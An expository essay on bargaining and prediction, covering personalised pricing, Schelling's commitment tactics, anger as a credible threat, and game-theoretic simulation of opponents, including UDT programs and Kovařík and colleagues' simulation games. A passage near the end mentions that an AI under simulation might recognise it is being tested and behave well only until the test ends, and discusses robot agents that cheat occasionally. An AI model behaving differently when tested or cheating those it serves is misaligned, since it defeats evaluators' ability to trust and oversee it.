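*Personalised Pricing* (2025) says that sellers can lose from price discrimination when it makes them compete harder for price-sensitive customers. Competition protects a buyer more when she has better alternatives. If the street were so long that nobody would walk to the far shop, each shop would be a monopolist at its own end, and better predictions would again raise its profit at its customers' expense.

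### Buyers who hide

Buyers can also respond to prediction. Suppose an online cinema shows one film this week and another next week, at no cost. It has 100 customers, half of whom would pay up to $10 for each film and half up to $4. If it keeps no records, it does best by charging $10 both weeks, selling 50 tickets each week and making $1,000 in total.

If it does keep records and its customers don't suspect anything, it charges $10 in the first week and notes who buys. In the second week, it charges those customers $10 again and everyone else $4. It now makes $1,200.

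But customers who know about the records have a reason to wait. Someone who would pay $10 can skip the first film, pass for a $4 customer, and save $6 on the second. To stop these customers from waiting, the cinema has to let them save as much on the first film, which means charging $4. Everyone buys at that price, so the cinema makes $400 but doesn't learn who would pay more. It then charges $10 in the second week and makes another $500. Its total is $900, which is $100 less than it would make if it couldn't keep records.

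The cinema can't avoid this by holding its price at $10. Once most of the $10 customers had bought, it would want to cut the price for everyone else, and the customers know that. If it could convince them that it would never use its records, it would make $1,000 again.

Bergemann and colleagues, citing Acquisti and Varian (2005), note that buyers have an incentive to hide how much they would pay when they expect sellers to use that information later. Dubé and Misra, citing Fudenberg and Villas-Boas (2006) among others, similarly warn that personalized pricing is profitable only if customers don't manipulate it. A ZipRecruiter customer could have got a lower price by describing its business differently. Dubé and Misra thought this unlikely because few customers would have known that prices varied, a false description would have brought them unsuitable job applicants, and the formula was too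 complicated to guess. But they could not check the descriptions, and they accept that customers might learn to manipulate the system in the longer run.

Buyers' ability to protect themselves therefore depends on how hard it is to hide what they would pay. Waiting a week for a film is easy. A shopper who wanted a supermarket to think she was short of money would have to keep buying brands she liked less, and the discount might not make up for that. Some of the information sellers use, such as where a customer lives, is hard to change.

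Telling buyers that sellers are tracking them doesn't always make buyers better off. *Personalized Pricing Through Strategic User Profiling in Social Networks* (2025) models people who adjust what they post online because sellers may use it to set prices. In that model, requiring sellers to obtain informed consent leaves most users worse off. A seller in the model who breaks a promise not to personalize prices raises its average revenue only slightly, and its revenue becomes less predictable.

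### The law in late 2026

Since November 2025, New York State has required most sellers who use an algorithm and personal data to set a price to say so next to the price. In June 2026 the state's legislature passed a ban on such pricing (Campbell 2026, *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive*). The governor had not signed it by mid-November, according to Smalley (2026), *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*. By then New York City's council had passed its own ban, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation and exceptions for genuine discounts and loyalty programmes. Seattle had enacted a ban in October, and New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland already had similar laws. The Federal Trade Commission has ordered nine companies, including Delta, Uber, Instacart and Walmart, to explain how they set prices. The orders are for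 a study, and the commission has not accused any of the companies of breaking the law, according to James (2026), *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*. The study also covers workers' pay, including whether the offers a driver receives depend on which offers that driver has accepted before.

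## Why can being bound or ignorant help the weaker side?

The cinema customer who waits a week is trying to make the seller's forecast less accurate. Thomas Schelling described a defence that works even against a perfect forecast, in which the buyer lowers the maximum he is willing to pay and makes sure the seller knows it.

In an example from Schelling's 1956 essay, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer. Suppose the seller would take as little as $16,000, and each knows the other's limit. Both would accept any price in between, so something else has to determine the price, as with the $10. Schelling argued that a person finally concedes because he thinks the other won't. The side that can convince the other that its offer is final therefore gets the best price.

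The buyer can't do this just by calling $16,000 his last offer, because the seller knows he would pay more. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that costs him $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. The next table shows his gain at each price, with a smaller bet for comparison.

| Price | Gain with no bet | Gain with a $5,000 bet | Gain with a $1,000 bet |
|---|---|---|---|
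| $16,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| $17,000 | $3,000 | −$2,000 | $2,000 |
| $18,000 | $2,000 | −$3,000 | $1,000 |
| $19,000 | $1,000 | −$4,000 | $0 |
| No sale | $0 | $0 | $0 |

With the $5,000 bet, the buyer would rather go without the house than pay $17,000 for it, so the seller must either accept $16,000 or lose the sale. A $1,000 bet could leave the buyer worse off, because the seller could still hold out for $18,000, and the buyer would pay it and lose the bet too. Schelling (1960) notes in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a penalty too small to change someone's choice is simply a loss to them.

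The buyer has put himself in the position Ana had when she made the only offer. He knows the seller's limit, offers exactly that, and keeps the whole $4,000 surplus. Once he has made the bet, refusing a higher price is best for him, so he isn't bluffing like Ben, who threatened to refuse anything under $5 but would have taken less.

Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993) that the idea came to him in graduate school, while he was reading reviews of a famous book on game theory instead of the book. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing it in practice.

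### Ways to be bound

Bets of this kind are rare, and the seller could try to get one cancelled by offering the third party a small sum. The third party might accept, because he wins nothing if the house sells for $16,000. The buyer could make this harder by betting with many people.

Sending an agent is more common. A company might authorise its agent to pay at most $16,000 when its directors can't meet again for months. If the seller knows this, he has no reason to argue with the agent. Schelling saw the same thing in diplomacy. American negotiators often conceded when they were free to agree to anything, but had a firm position when they were bound by a law that Congress had no time to change.

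An agent can also have different incentives from the person it represents. An insurance company can make a more convincing threat to go to court than a private motorist can, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases.

People can also stake their reputation in public. Suppose union leaders want a wage of $2 and expect the employer to offer $1.60. They may persuade their members that the employer can afford $2, and even that any negotiator who comes back with much less must be incompetent. They would then risk their positions by accepting $1.80. This works only if the members can see both the demand and the result, so the employer may try to keep the talks secret. The demand also needs some rationale. A union can hold out for $2, or for a rise that matches the cost of living, but it would struggle to explain why $2.07 is acceptable and $2.02 isn't.

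The last method is to remove one's own alternatives. If a driver speeds up until she can no longer stop, and another driver realises it, he has to give way. Schelling, borrowing a legal term, said that the first driver has left the other the "last clear chance" to prevent the crash. Similarly, an official can spend the year's budget so early that the government can hardly refuse to provide more.

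### What binding requires

Like Ben's bet in the $10 example, all of these methods work only if the other side learns of the commitment in time and believes it. The commitment also has to come first. Schelling imagined a society in which the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding. If the buyer says "$16,000, cross my heart" before the seller speaks, he gets the house for $16,000, but if the seller has already said "$19,000, cross my heart", the buyer pays $19,000. If they bargain by letter, both may commit themselves before either letter arrives, and then there is no sale.

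Both sides can often try to bind themselves in this way, but seldom equally well. A union that deals with many employers can say that a concession to one would weaken its position with all the others. An employer with a single plant and a single union can't make that argument. Schelling also thought that neither side can usually be sure how strong a real commitment is. The other side can exploit this uncertainty by offering a way out. For example, an employer might add fringe benefits that nobody can convert into a wage figure, so that the union's leaders can say they kept their promise. The union's pledge is weaker from the start if the employer can already see this way out.

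A party may also bind itself to demanding more than the other side can give. Suppose the seller's true limit is $17,000, but the buyer has guessed $16,000 and made his $5,000 bet. The sale falls through, although the two had a $3,000 surplus to share. To bind itself well, a party therefore has to forecast the other side's limit, just as it does to make a good final offer. A party that predicts badly has to settle for a milder commitment or accept that some deals will fail.

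People who can bind themselves to a demand ask for less than the theory predicts. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had pairs divide €12 in an ultimatum game. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder nothing, so the surplus was €10. In one version, the responder could first set a minimum that the proposer saw and the responder could not lower. A responder who cared only about money, and expected the same of the proposer, would have set it at €10. Responders asked for only about half of the money. Proposers in the ordinary ultimatum game, who had the same incentive to be greedy, were greedier.

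When responders could commit, almost every pair reached a deal in the later rounds, while pairs in the ordinary game still sometimes failed to. Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain the results. They also describe two related experiments. Fershtman and Gneezy found in 2001 that sending a delegate helps whichever side sends one, if the other side can see the delegate's incentives. In a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues, responders chose a minimum share and a penalty for accepting less. Many chose penalties too small to bind them, although proposers conceded more to responders who were bound.

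### Not hearing the demand

A bound party has a reason to turn down the other side's demand, but a party that never receives the demand doesn't need one. In an example of Schelling's, two people parachute into unfamiliar country and have to find each other. Each would rather not do the walking. One announces over the radio that he can send messages but not receive them, and that he will wait where he is. Proposing to meet halfway would be pointless because he wouldn't hear her, so the other walks the whole distance.

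Schelling tried a version of this on an informal sample, using questionnaires and a map. One parachutist knew where the other had landed, the other did not, and both knew this. Most of the uninformed players stayed put, and nearly all of the informed ones walked the whole way. He gave no numbers for this version, so it is more an illustration than a measurement. The better-informed player loses here because only she can bring about the meeting they both want.

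In another of Schelling's games, two players each pick one of five letters, and win money only if they pick the same one. Each letter is worth a different amount to each player. If only one of them knows both sets of prizes, the other can't do her a favour even if he wants to, so he may as well choose the letter that pays him most. She then does best to choose it too. Most people in Schelling's small sample did this.

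Being out of reach also protects people from threats. A kidnapper who can't contact the victim's family can't demand a ransom, and Schelling suggested, without much hope, a law that would lock up the relatives as soon as someone was kidnapped. The secret ballot protects voters because they can't prove how they voted, so anyone who threatened or bribed them would never know whether it had worked.

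But the person making the threat has to know that it won't get through. If he doesn't, he may make it anyway and then feel obliged to carry it out. For this reason, Schelling advised soldiers facing a riot to look impassive and catch nobody's eye, so that the crowd can see its threats have no effect. Becoming unreachable also doesn't help once the other side has committed itself. And since anyone can claim to have a broken radio, the other parachutist may not believe the claim.

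### Choosing not to look

In the demand game over $10, a player can improve his share by refusing to look at the other player's demand before naming his own. Suppose Ana names her demand first and Ben sees it before naming his. His best response is to demand whatever she leaves, so she demands $9 and he gets $1.

Now suppose that before Ana names her demand, Ben arranges not to see it, and she watches him do so. She still moves first, but he can no longer adjust to what she does. If she demands $9 and he demands $5, they both get nothing. They are effectively naming their demands at the same time. The rules don't favour any particular split, but an even one is the obvious choice. When Schelling asked 40 people to claim a share of $100 without communicating with their partner, 36 of them claimed exactly $50. If Ana and Ben think the same way, Ben gets $5 by not looking, instead of $1.

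He keeps this advantage only if Ana can tell whether he is looking. Whatever she demands, he does at least as well by looking and taking the rest as by naming a number blind. If she can't tell, she should therefore assume that he will look, and she should demand $9. If he then demands $5 without looking, he gets nothing. The same condition applied to the song buyer who knew little about her own taste.

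Poulsen and Roos (2010), in *Do people make strategic commitments?*, tested whether people would work this out. According to their working paper, *Do People Make Strategic Moves?* (2009), 254 people in Copenhagen played 15 rounds of a demand game over 100 points, worth about $3.60. Each person stayed either first or second mover throughout and played a randomly chosen partner each round. In one version, the second mover decided whether to see the first mover's demand, and the first mover learned of this decision before making the demand. In another, the second mover had the same choice, but the first mover didn't learn of the decision. In a third, the second mover always saw the demand.

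| Did the second mover look? | Second mover's average | First mover's average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, with no choice | 34.6 | 48.9 | 83.5 |
| Yes, and the first mover knew | 31.2 | 45.9 | 77.1 |
| No, and the first mover knew | 46.3 | 46.1 | 92.4 |
| No, but the first mover didn't know | 21.4 | 23.8 | 45.2 |

When the first mover would know whether they had looked, fewer than 40 percent of second movers declined to look in the first round, but more than 85 percent declined by the end. They seem to have learned this partly from experience, because those who had earned more by not looking were more likely to decline again. When the first mover wouldn't know, second movers mostly looked from the start, and on average only 18 percent declined.

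First movers demanded 63 points on average from someone who had looked and 50 from someone who hadn't, yet they earned about 46 in both cases. Many second movers who saw a large demand asked for more than was left, which gave both players nothing. In the version where second movers always saw the demand, 70 percent asked for too much when the first mover demanded 80. The 15 points that second movers gained by not looking therefore came almost entirely from deals that would otherwise have failed. Second movers chose whether to look, however, so some of the difference may reflect who made which choice, and when. First movers lost much less than the theory predicts when second movers didn't look, because people had never let them take nearly everything.

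### Is weakness usually just a cost?

The blog post *Critiquing the value of weakness* (2011) accepts that examples like these can work, but argues that they matter little. In its example, a house will sell for between $94,000 and $108,000, and the two sides would probably settle near $100,000. The buyer emails an offer of $95,000 and leaves for a year in Namibia, where nobody can reach her. Her lawyer can sign the contract but can't negotiate, so the seller accepts. But someone who really couldn't communicate for a year would lose far more than $5,000 in other ways. Over a lifetime, most weaknesses do more harm than good. If people can switch a weakness off whenever they like, it isn't a real weakness, and others soon notice.

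Schelling's essay answers much of this question. Suppose the house is worth $20,000 to the buyer because it is close to his business. He could move the business until the house was worth only $16,000 to him and then get it for $16,000, but he would be no better off than if he had paid $20,000. With the bet, he gets a $20,000 house for $16,000 and owes no penalty, because the penalty applies only if he pays more. Schelling later described a commitment as a selective, irreversible cut in one's own payoffs that the other side can see. A good commitment makes a person worse off only in cases that he doesn't expect to arise, while a general weakness makes him worse off whatever happens.

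This reply works for contracts, instructions to agents and a single decision not to look. It works less well for lasting handicaps such as a reputation for being unreasonable, which may put people off dealing with someone at all. According to the blog post, the states that get some use out of seeming crazy are weak ones with few other options. This is consistent with Schelling's argument, since he claimed only that weakness is often strength in bargaining.

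Poulsen and Roos's experiment supports both sides of this argument, since declining to look helped the second mover when the first mover knew about it and hurt the second mover when the first mover didn't.

### Anger as a commitment

Schelling remarked that a man who threatens to stab himself on someone's porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. A calm negotiator finds it hard to seem as stubborn as a person who really is stubborn. In the late 1980s, the economist Robert Frank developed this idea into a theory of what emotions are for. An angry person will give up money to punish someone who has treated him badly. Each outburst leaves him worse off, but people who see that he has a temper hesitate to take advantage of him. On this account, natural selection could have favoured anger because it makes threats credible without a contract.

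The theory holds only if others can tell in advance who will get angry, and if angry people actually carry out their threats. Neither is obvious, since people would gain most by looking angry while avoiding the harm a real outburst would do them. If enough people did that, others could learn nothing from angry looks.

Van Leeuwen, Noussair and colleagues (2014), in *Predictably Angry*, tested both parts. They photographed 131 people in Tilburg, the Netherlands, who then played as responders in an ultimatum game over €9. Proposers could offer €2 and keep €7, or offer €5 and keep €4. All 62 responders who were offered €5 accepted, but 20 of the 69 who were offered €2 refused. In Amsterdam, 304 observers then looked at pairs of photos or short silent videos, each pair showing one person who had refused €2 and one who had accepted it, and guessed who had refused. With photos, they were right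 almost 55 percent of the time. The published version (2018) describes this as 10 percent better than random guessing. It also reports that responders angered by a low offer were more likely to refuse it.

With videos, the observers did no better than chance overall. When the person who refused was among the angriest quarter, they were right about 60 percent of the time with either photos or videos. Always picking the less symmetrical face would have been right 69 percent of the time, but that may be luck, since there were only 20 refusers and several facial measurements to choose from.

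The proposers in Tilburg never saw the responders, so the experiment doesn't show whether an angry disposition earns better offers. *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* (Reed, DeScioli and Pinker, 2014) came closer to testing this. Its proposers saw a film clip of a responder with an angry or a neutral face, together with a written demand. They offered more to the angry face when the demand was for 70 percent of the money, but the expression made no difference when the demand was for an even split, which people would have believed anyway. However, the responders were actors who never had to accept or refuse an offer, so the study shows only that looking angry can bring better offers.

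Van Leeuwen and colleagues also describe an experiment by Jaschke and others in which the responders were real. Proposers offered more to people who looked trustworthy, but those people were no more likely than others to refuse a low offer. People who looked dominant would have settled for less, but the proposers didn't notice.

The Tilburg figures give an idea of how accurately a proposer would need to read faces before a responder gained from having a temper. She averages €4.97 if she offers everyone €2, and €4 if she offers everyone €5. Offering €5 earns her more only when the chance that €2 will be refused is above 43 percent. If she judged faces with the observers' 55 percent accuracy, only a third of the people she expected to refuse would do so, and she should still offer them €2. She would need to be right about 65 percent of the time before she could earn more by acting on her judgment.

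If she could tell perfectly who would refuse €2, she would offer €5 to those 20 people and €2 to the other 49, and her average would rise to €6.13. The people with real tempers would get €5 instead of nothing, while someone who only looked angry would get €2.

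## When does accurate prediction hurt the predictor?

A Tilburg proposer who could identify every hot-tempered person would pay some people more and still end up with more money herself. In other games, a perfect forecast can leave the predictor with less than it would have got without one.

Vladimir Slepnev described a simple case in 2011, which Soares and Fallenstein retell. A human plays the demand game over $10 against a program that follows UDT and can simulate her completely. She doesn't really know how UDT works, but she has heard that the program is a very powerful predictor. She reasons that it will foresee whatever she writes and ask for what is left, so she writes 9. The program foresees this and writes 1. (Writing 10 would be riskier. The program would then get nothing whatever it wrote, so it would have no reason to write 0.)

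A UDT responder in an ultimatum game would turn down $1 from a proposer who predicts well, because the proposer's offer depends on a forecast of the responder's policy. The same kind of agent settles for $1 here, where Slepnev's human makes no such detailed forecast. In the formal version of UDT that Soares and Fallenstein examine, the program goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst, looking for a proof that one of its policies would earn that payoff. Because it can simulate the human, it can prove that she writes 9, and the most it can then prove it will earn is $1. A UDT agent ignores its observations when choosing a policy, but the program calculated the 9 rather than observing it, so it treats the 9 as fixed.

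Soares and Fallenstein compare the human's position to a first-mover advantage. They find it unsatisfactory that greater predictive power can harm an agent.

How much the forecast harms the program depends on what would have happened without it. If both sides would have asked for $5, the forecast costs the program $4. If their demands would have clashed half the time, leaving each with $2.50 on average, it costs the program $1.50. But if the human would have stubbornly asked for $9 anyway, the forecast earns the program $1, because asking for $5 would have left it with nothing.

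### How accurate does the forecast have to be?

Suppose the program asks for $5 when it mispredicts the human. If she writes 9, she then gets nothing. If the program is right with probability p, writing 9 earns her 9p dollars on average. Writing 5 earns her $5 whether or not the program predicts her correctly, as long as it never asks for more than $5. She therefore does better with 9 when p is above 5/9, or about 56 percent.

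| Her demand | Her average if the program is right 80% of the time | Accuracy at which it beats demanding $5 |
|---|---|---|
| $6 | $4.80 | 83% |
| $7 | $5.60 | 71% |
| $8 | $6.40 | 63% |
| $9 | $7.20 | 56% |

The larger the demand, the less accurate the predictor has to be for the demand to be worth making. If the predictor misreads her, the player being predicted gets nothing whether she asked for $6 or $9, so once she takes that risk she may as well ask for a lot. The comments under a blog post, *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, include a smaller version with $3 to divide, in which demanding $2 beats demanding $1 as soon as the forecast is right more than half the time.

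These thresholds are low because they apply to a program that always acts on its forecast. A sensible program would also take into account how common demands for $9 are. Say that out of 1,000 people, 950 write 5 and 50 write 9, and that the program's forecast is right 90 percent of the time for both groups. It will then forecast a 9 for 45 of the people who write 9 and for 95 of the people who write 5. Since most of the people it forecasts to write 9 have written 5, asking them for $5 earns it $3.39 on average, while asking for $1 earns it $1, so it asks for $5. Everyone who writes 9 therefore gets nothing, even though the program's forecasts are 90 percent accurate.

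The program gives way only if it assigns a probability above 80 percent to the person having written 9. With these numbers, that requires a forecast that is right almost 99 percent of the time. If greedy demands were more common, a less accurate forecast would be enough. So a person who wants to exploit a predictor needs it to be accurate and to start with a high enough probability that she would make a greedy demand.

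### Does the human predict the machine?

One commenter on the blog post objected that the human is also a perfect predictor, because she correctly foresees that the program will write 1. On this view, both sides are predictors, and the program loses because it can only react. The reply was that she has no general ability to predict the program. She knows only that it foresees her choice and responds as well as it can, and she deduces the rest. The same reasoning would fail against a program that predicted badly.

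The objection is right that the human has to know something about her opponent. Writing 9 would be less safe if the program sometimes wrote 5 at random, although a program that simply takes its best response has no reason to do that. But how much each side knows doesn't decide who wins. The program knows everything about her and she knows only one fact about it, yet she wins because only the program's number depends on the other side's.

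Another commenter pointed out that the outcome would be the same if the human showed the program her number and left the room. Schelling's parachutist gets the same advantage by announcing where he is and saying that his receiver is broken. The human doesn't need to announce her number, because the program finds it out by itself.

### Chicken and the paradox of omniscience

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive straight. Each driver most wants to drive straight while the other swerves, and least wants to crash. The next table ranks the outcomes for each driver from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

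| | Ben swerves | Ben drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Ana swerves | Ana 3, Ben 3 | Ana 2, Ben 4 |
| Ana drives on | Ana 4, Ben 2 | Ana 1, Ben 1 |

Suppose Ana can predict Ben perfectly, and he knows it. If he is going to swerve, she will drive on, and he gets 2. If he is going to drive on, she will swerve, and he gets 4. He therefore drives on, and Ana gets 2.

The political scientist Steven Brams calls this the paradox of omniscience. *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games* (Brams and Kilgour, 2017) defines it as a perfect predictor ending up with an outcome that ranks lower for him than for the player he predicts. The paper considers games in which each player has two actions and ranks the four outcomes without ties. There are 78 such games, not counting those that differ only in how the players or actions are labelled. The paradox arises in six of them, and all six have two equilibria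 in which neither player randomises.

Accurate prediction can hurt the predictor when a game has two equilibria. Ana predicts Ben's move and always gives her best response, so Ben can choose between two outcomes. In Chicken, both outcomes are equilibria, one better for him and the other better for her, and he picks the one he prefers.

The paradox compares Ana's payoff with Ben's, but how much prediction hurts her depends on what she would have got without it. If we treat the ranks as amounts of money, Chicken has a third equilibrium in which each driver tosses a coin and averages 2.5. In that case, prediction lowers Ana's payoff from 2.5 to 2. If Ben would otherwise have swerved for her, it lowers her payoff from 4 to 2. If she would have swerved for him anyway, she loses nothing. She can't gain from prediction here, because she could get at least 2 without it by swerving.

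In some similar games, the predictor can benefit from her prediction. Suppose Ana and Ben want to spend the evening together, but she prefers a concert and he prefers a football match. Each gets 2 at their own favourite event and 1 at the other's, and both get nothing if they go to different places. If they can't communicate and each chooses at random, as in the game's mixed-strategy equilibrium, they often miss each other and average two thirds each. If Ana can predict Ben and he knows it, he goes to the match and she joins him, which gives her 1 and him 2. Ben gains more than Ana, but she is still better off than without the prediction.

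Kovařík and colleagues say that in games where each side prefers a different equilibrium, prediction may be bad, neutral or good for the predictor, depending on which equilibrium it replaces. They include Chicken among games where randomising is worse for both players than either of the other equilibria. This is true of the concert and the match, but not of Chicken with the payoffs above, where the driver who swerves gets only 2.

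### When the predictor makes mistakes in Chicken

Now suppose Ana's forecast is sometimes wrong, but she always acts on it. With the payoffs above, Ben does better by driving on if her forecast is right more than half the time.

| Ana's accuracy | Ben's average if he drives on | Ben's average if he swerves | Ana's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 75% | 3.25 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 3.7 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
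| 100% | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Better forecasts help Ana here only by preventing crashes. Even with a perfect forecast, she gets less than the 2.5 she could have expected from tossing coins. If the forecast is poor, she would do better to ignore it and always swerve.

A rank of 1 understates how bad a crash is. If a crash has a payoff of -100 for each driver and the other payoffs stay the same, Ben should drive on only if Ana is right more than 98 percent of the time. Her mistakes protect her because Ben can't count on her to get out of the way. Similarly, when failing to agree would be a disaster for both sides in bargaining, the other side can safely push around a nearly perfect predictor but may find a fairly good one too dangerous to challenge.

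In an even simpler example from the blog post's comments, a rock resting on the accelerator beats any intelligent driver at Chicken, provided the other driver can see it. One commenter replied that the rock wins because it has nothing to lose, not because it is stupid. That explanation fits the rock but not Slepnev's human, who would much rather have $5 than nothing. She can refuse to yield only because she trusts the program to detect that she will.

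Another commenter concluded that an all-knowing player would refuse to play Chicken. That makes sense if staying at home is better than swerving in public. Refusing doesn't help in the demand game, since a program that refused to play would give up its dollar.

### Games in which prediction helps both sides

Prediction can also make possible an agreement that neither side could otherwise rely on. Brams and Kilgour find that in eight of the 78 games, a good enough predictor lets both players reach an outcome they prefer to the equilibrium. In each of these games, the outcome ranks at least as high for the predictor as for the other player.

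One of the eight looks like a problem of trust, if we give the actions suitable names.

| | Ben is honest | Ben cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Ana deals with him | Ana 4, Ben 3 | Ana 1, Ben 4 |
| Ana stays away | Ana 2, Ben 1 | Ana 3, Ben 2 |

Ben prefers cheating to honesty whatever Ana does. She knows this and stays away, so she gets 3 and he gets 2. If she can predict him perfectly, she stays away if he will cheat and deals with him if he will be honest. He is therefore honest, so she gets 4 and he gets 3.

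In three of the eight games, Ben does better by being honest only if Ana is right more than three quarters of the time. In the other five, the threshold is one half. Both figures come from treating the ranks as amounts. If Ben cared much more about getting his best outcome than about the differences between the others, his threshold would be higher. Brams and Kilgour give an example in which it rises from one half to 78 percent.

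They apply one of the eight games to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which other writers have often described as Chicken. In both games, the Soviet Union can withdraw its missiles or keep them, and the United States can blockade Cuba or bomb the missile sites. The games differ only in how the United States ranks the outcomes.

| Outcome | Soviet rank | American rank in Chicken | American rank in Brams and Kilgour's version |
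|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade, missiles withdrawn | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Air strike, missiles withdrawn | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Blockade, missiles kept | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Air strike, missiles kept | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Suppose the United States can predict the Soviet choice. In Chicken, if it foresees the missiles staying, its best response is to stop at a blockade and accept them. The Soviet Union therefore keeps the missiles and gets its best outcome. In the other version, the best American response to the missiles staying is an air strike, which is the worst outcome for the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union therefore withdraws them, and both sides get their second-best outcome. Without prediction, that version has only a randomised equilibrium, in which each side averages a payoff of 2.5.

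The historical evidence for Brams and Kilgour's ranking is weaker than the logic. They quote American statements such as Robert Kennedy's that if the Soviets didn't remove the bases, "we would remove them", but a government that was playing Chicken would have said the same thing to look determined. Brams and Kilgour also acknowledge that the two sides didn't choose independently, since the Soviet leaders were responding to a blockade they could see.

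Still, the comparison shows that the other side can exploit a predictor whose best response to a tough move is to give way.

### Choosing whether to predict

In these examples, the predictor gets a forecast whether she wants one or not, so she can't avoid harm by choosing not to look. Kovařík and colleagues give her that choice in what they call a simulation game. They take any two-player game and let one player, the simulator, pay a cost to learn what the other will do. If she does, she makes her best response, and her payoff is what that response earns minus the cost. The other player never finds out whether she has simulated him, or can't react if he does.

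If simulation costs too much, the predictor never uses it, and the players play the original game. If somebody pays her to simulate, she always does, because nothing else can earn her more than the best response plus the subsidy. The simulated player then leads, choosing the action that leaves him best off once she best-responds to it.

In what Kovařík and colleagues call the commitment game, Ben chooses Left or Right, Ana chooses Up or Down, and Ana can simulate Ben. Leading, which means making the choice that the other player responds to, helps Ben at Ana's expense.

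| | Ben plays Left | Ben plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Ana plays Up | Ana 0, Ben 3 | Ana 1, Ben 2 |
| Ana plays Down | Ana 2, Ben 1 | Ana 0, Ben 0 |

Playing Right costs Ben $1 whatever Ana does, so without simulation he plays Left. Ana expects this and plays Down. She gets $2 and he gets $1, and this is the only equilibrium.

Now suppose someone pays Ana a few cents to simulate Ben. If Ben plays Left, she will see it and play Down, and he gets $1. If he plays Right, she will see it and play Up, and he gets $2. He therefore plays Right. Ana's payoff falls from $2 to $1 plus a few cents, and Ben's rises from $1 to $2. Giving up $1 makes sense for Ben now because Ana will notice and change her own action. Schelling's house buyer did something similar with his bet, except that he had to make sure the seller heard about it.

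If simulation is free but nobody pays Ana to use it, the old equilibrium still exists alongside the new one. Ana can play Down without simulating Ben, and if he expects that, he plays Left. But this equilibrium is fragile, because if there is any chance that Ben will play Right by mistake, Ana does better to simulate him. Once he expects her to do so, he chooses Right.

Being able to simulate Ben can also hurt Ana when she has to pay a small fee to do it. If the fee is 10 cents, there is an equilibrium in which Ben plays Right 95 percent of the time, while Ana simulates him half the time and otherwise plays Up without looking. She averages 95 cents and he averages $2. She is free not to simulate, but she can't do any better given how Ben is playing. She would have made $2 if simulation had been impossible.

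Prediction can hurt the predictor outside the six games with Brams's paradox. In the commitment game, Ana loses $1 because she can predict Ben. This isn't an example of the paradox, because with simulation both players get their second-best outcome, so Ana doesn't rank her result lower than Ben ranks his. The original game also has only one equilibrium.

### Trust, pure conflict and passwords

Kovařík and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result about games where the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the player who might be simulated. They define these as games in which both players would do better than in any existing equilibrium if that player could openly commit to an action. In all such games, except some with ties, simulation creates a new equilibrium that is better for both players, as long as it reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount.

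In one example, Alice can simulate the AI of the company managing her savings. In the better equilibrium, she does so five times out of six. This rate is just enough to deter the company from cheating more, so it stays the same if the price of simulation falls from $7,000 to $1,000. But the company cheats less often at the lower price, 1 percent of the time instead of 7 percent.

This works only if the AI that Alice tests is the one she later deals with. Kovařík and colleagues warn that a company could give her false source code or change the code later. An AI might also recognise that it is being tested and behave well until the test ends.

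In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, prediction never hurts the predictor. Suppose Ben picks a whole number from 1 to 10 and Ana tries to guess it. He pays her $1 if she is right, and she pays him $1 if she is wrong. Without simulation, she loses 80 cents a round on average. If she can simulate him for free, she wins $1 every time. Ben can't exploit her best response, because any outcome that is better for her is worse for him.

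Splitting $10 differs from that kind of contest because Ana and Ben both lose if they fail to agree. Slepnev's human can get the program to accept $1 only because the program prefers $1 to nothing. If the sponsor paid out the whole $10 whatever happened, and only the split was undecided, a threat to spoil the deal would be useless.

Prediction can also hurt both sides. In another of Kovařík and colleagues' examples, Ana invites Ben to start a business that would earn each of them 100. He would keep the profits in an account with a four-letter password. If she guesses the password, she can steal the money and end up with 200, while he ends up with −10. If she guesses wrong, she goes to jail. With 456,976 possible passwords, she wouldn't try, so Ben can safely join her. But if she could easily simulate his choice of password, she would take the money. Ben foresees this and turns her down, so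 each loses the 100 they would have earned.

In this example, a high price for simulation would help them both. Stealing raises her payoff by 100, so she wouldn't simulate Ben if it cost her more than that. Kovařík and colleagues combine the password problem with a chance for the simulated player to cheat. They find that at a price just above 100, the simulator still checks for cheating now and then, but stealing isn't worth it. Cheating happens less than 1 percent of the time, and the two players earn roughly 100 and 75. If simulation is free or unavailable, they don't do business and earn nothing.

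### When the predicted side can roll dice

A simulator who learns exactly which password Ben will choose must also be able to predict any random process he uses to choose it. That is a strong assumption, since he could use a physical source of randomness that no simulation can reproduce. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies a simulator who learns only the odds. If she simulates a player who picks rock, paper or scissors with a fair die, she learns only that each has a one-in-three chance, which doesn't help her choose a move.

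This change makes passwords safe again. Ana would learn only that Ben draws his password at random, so he can join her business.

The predictor can also lose the benefit of simulation in simple problems of trust. Suppose Alice can lend Bob $100,000, and a robot acts on his behalf. If the robot is honest, Alice and Bob each make $20,000. If it cheats, it takes her $100,000. Alice can pay $2,000 to simulate the robot and find out how likely it is to cheat. Bob can do better with a robot that cheats occasionally than with one that is always honest. Once Alice has paid for the simulation, she can't recover the $2,000, so she will lend to any robot if she expects at least to break even on the loan. A robot that is honest five times out of six just meets that standard.

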